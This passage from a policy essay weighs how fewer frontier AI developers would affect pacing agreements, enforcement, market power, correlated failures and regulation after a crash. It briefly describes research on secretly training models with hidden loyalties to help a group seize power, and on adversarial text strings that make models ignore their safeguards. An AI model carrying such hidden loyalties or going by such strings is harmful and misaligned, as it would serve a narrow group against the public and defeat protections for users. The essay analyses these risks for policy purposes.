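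The FAA's record shows why a regulator may struggle when it oversees very few companies. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so the FAA had no other American manufacturer to compare it with. The agency relied on Boeing's expertise and let the company's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did.

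A government may also hesitate to punish a company it can't replace. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted that it had helped clients evade taxes. Arthur Andersen had collapsed three years earlier, leaving only four large firms. Prosecutors settled with KPMG for $456 million instead of taking it to trial, which might have destroyed it. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three large firms.

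When the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could switch to OpenAI or Google. If only two developers were left, the same order could remove half the supply of frontier models. The government could enforce a pacing rule without cutting off customers, by barring a company that broke it from training or releasing its next model while leaving its current models on sale.

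### Which survivors would be easiest to bind

The record so far gives some idea of which developers would join an agreement:

| Developer | Leader publicly backed pacing in September 2026 | Signed the White House accord | Frontier Model Forum member in 2025 | Line-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Broad and narrow |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Broad |
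| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Broad |
| Meta | Not among those named | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Microsoft | Not among those named | No | Yes | Narrow and hyperscalers only |

In the narrow line-up, Microsoft replaces OpenAI and xAI, and the leaders of both those companies backed pacing. Microsoft might well support it too, since its draft code puts human control above capability. Still, a shakeout could replace companies that have already promised something with one that hasn't.

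Hyperscalers have other reasons to accept limits. A serious accident could drive users away from Google's search engine and buyers away from Microsoft's office software, so both have more to lose than a company that sells only AI. They could also afford to slow down. By contrast, Anthropic's payments to its suppliers are due to far exceed its current revenue from late 2027. A pacing agreement wouldn't stop it from selling its existing models, but customers might not double their spending on models that had stopped improving. A capital-dependent lab may sincerely want to slow down but find that its contracts make this very expensive.

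However, AI is only one of a hyperscaler board's many concerns, and an order to withdraw a model would hurt a hyperscaler less than it would hurt Anthropic. Hyperscalers also have more political influence. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million lobbying the federal government, while OpenAI spent less than $2 million. The labs have been catching up, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group in February 2026, but they lack the hyperscalers' offices, data centers and users in nearly every congressional district.

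On current evidence, a voluntary agreement looks most likely with the broad line-up, even though it includes more companies, because all five developers have already signed one. A government could inspect and fine the hyperscalers most easily, but would have the most difficulty overruling them.

### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among American developers would last only until someone else overtook them. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and continue at full speed. If American developers slow to half speed, Chinese developers catch up in 16 months. At three quarters of full speed, it takes 32 months. The lead may last longer if Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American models, because slower American progress would then slow Chinese progress too.

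A shakeout in the United States would do nothing to prevent this. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips out of China while seeking cooperation on safety. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills on chip controls and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The American and Chinese governments have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. That could help in an emergency, but an agreement to slow down would require far more, because each side would have to verify compliance inside the other's data centers.

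Open-weight models also limit what an agreement could achieve. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads and more than 100 experts help to write, notes that developers can't recall these models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. If open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, a pacing agreement can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it can't prevent it unless open-weight developers join too.

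The delay may still be worthwhile. Amodei argues that another year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk, because these models are now capable enough for researchers to see what goes wrong. Security teams could also use the time to prepare for attacks that cheaper models will later make possible.

### Power over customers and governments

Even if a few survivors were easier to hold to an agreement, they would have more power over everyone else. They could charge more, favor their own products or refuse to serve competitors. According to Fudenberg and Koh, critics of pacing, including Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

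Open-weight models limit this power, because few customers will pay a high price for ordinary tasks that a cheap model can do. A limit on frontier capabilities would weaken the leaders' position, since competitors could catch up while the leaders waited. The critics' objection is therefore strongest against rules that also make entering the market expensive, such as a licensing process that only large companies could afford. Rules that apply only above a high capability threshold would avoid much of that problem.

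Political power is harder to limit. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, OpenAI reached an agreement with it instead. The government had a choice of developers, so it could get what it wanted and Anthropic's refusal had less effect. If only one developer had been left, its refusal would have mattered much more, whether its reasons were good or bad.

The worst case is that someone uses advanced AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could do this if it alone had access to the most powerful systems, or if it secretly trained them to be loyal to itself. With several independent developers, other companies' models could help detect and resist such an attempt. But each additional developer is another organization whose leaders might attempt it and whose models might be stolen. Outside auditors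 who check for hidden loyalties, and rules that prevent any one person from controlling a model, would help regardless of the number of developers.

### Failures that spread

If many services depend on the same model, one flaw can disable all of them. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report warned that finance, healthcare and other critical sectors could become vulnerable in this way. Ordinary software had a similar failure in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

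Suppose each frontier model has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. With five equally popular models, there is about a 5% chance that at least one fails, but each failure affects only a fifth of users. With a single model, there is a 1% chance that it fails for everyone. The average share of users affected is the same, but a failure of the only model would probably do far more damage, because nobody could switch to another.

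But having more developers doesn't guarantee that their models will fail independently. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues developed strings of text that made open-weight models ignore their safeguards, and found that some of the strings also worked on commercial models from other companies. Developers also share cloud providers and chips. A hospital that pays for a second developer's model and regularly tests that it can switch may be safer in a market with three developers than a hospital that relies on a single model in a market with six.

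### Rivals and employees as critics

Competitors have the computing power and expertise to test each other's models thoroughly, and a commercial reason to publish the faults they find. If the number of developers fell from five to two, only one rival could examine each company's models, instead of four, and the two might prefer to keep quiet about each other. But rivals aren't neutral judges, and independent testers such as Gray Swan, FAR.AI and Britain's AI Security Institute don't depend on there being many developers. If these testers had secure funding and a legal right of access, they could make up for much of the lost scrutiny.

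Competition for staff can also spread good practices. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This works only if candidates have other offers. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to please Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. He also argues that Anthropic's success encourages others to race toward more powerful AI as well as to copy its safety work.

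An employee who objects to a company's behavior needs somewhere else to work. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic before deciding to leave the industry, according to The Times of Israel. If only three hyperscalers remained at the frontier, a safety researcher who resigned from one would have two similar employers to choose from, and might keep quiet for fear of upsetting both. Researchers can also work for evaluators, universities or governments, but these offer much less access to frontier models. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which California's SB 53 includes, would become more important as the number of employers fell.

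### Whether a weakened industry would resist less

Some campaigners expect a crash to make regulation easier. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that distracted executives who were short of money would struggle to fight restrictions, while journalists and the public turned against them. It recommends that campaigners organize before the crash so they can use the opportunity.

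Commenters replied that larger companies would buy the failing labs and that people would keep using AI. They thought most of the anger would come from investors, who are used to losing money on risky companies. The essay itself raises the difficulty that people would be most skeptical about AI after a crash and might laugh at warnings that it could become dangerously powerful.

WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 supports both sides. Within days, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which imposed strict new accounting and auditing rules on listed companies. This shows that a weakened industry can lose a political fight quickly. But the law dealt with the fraud that had cost investors money. After an AI crash, lawmakers might concentrate on circular financing and hidden debts, and leave the pace of AI development alone.

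The companies that survived a squeeze would also be the strongest. If OpenAI failed, Google or Microsoft might face less political competition and could tell lawmakers that the industry had suffered enough. Regulators would therefore have their best chance to act while several labs were still short of money. But governments would also be most worried about jobs and share prices then, and the labs would be least able to afford a delay.
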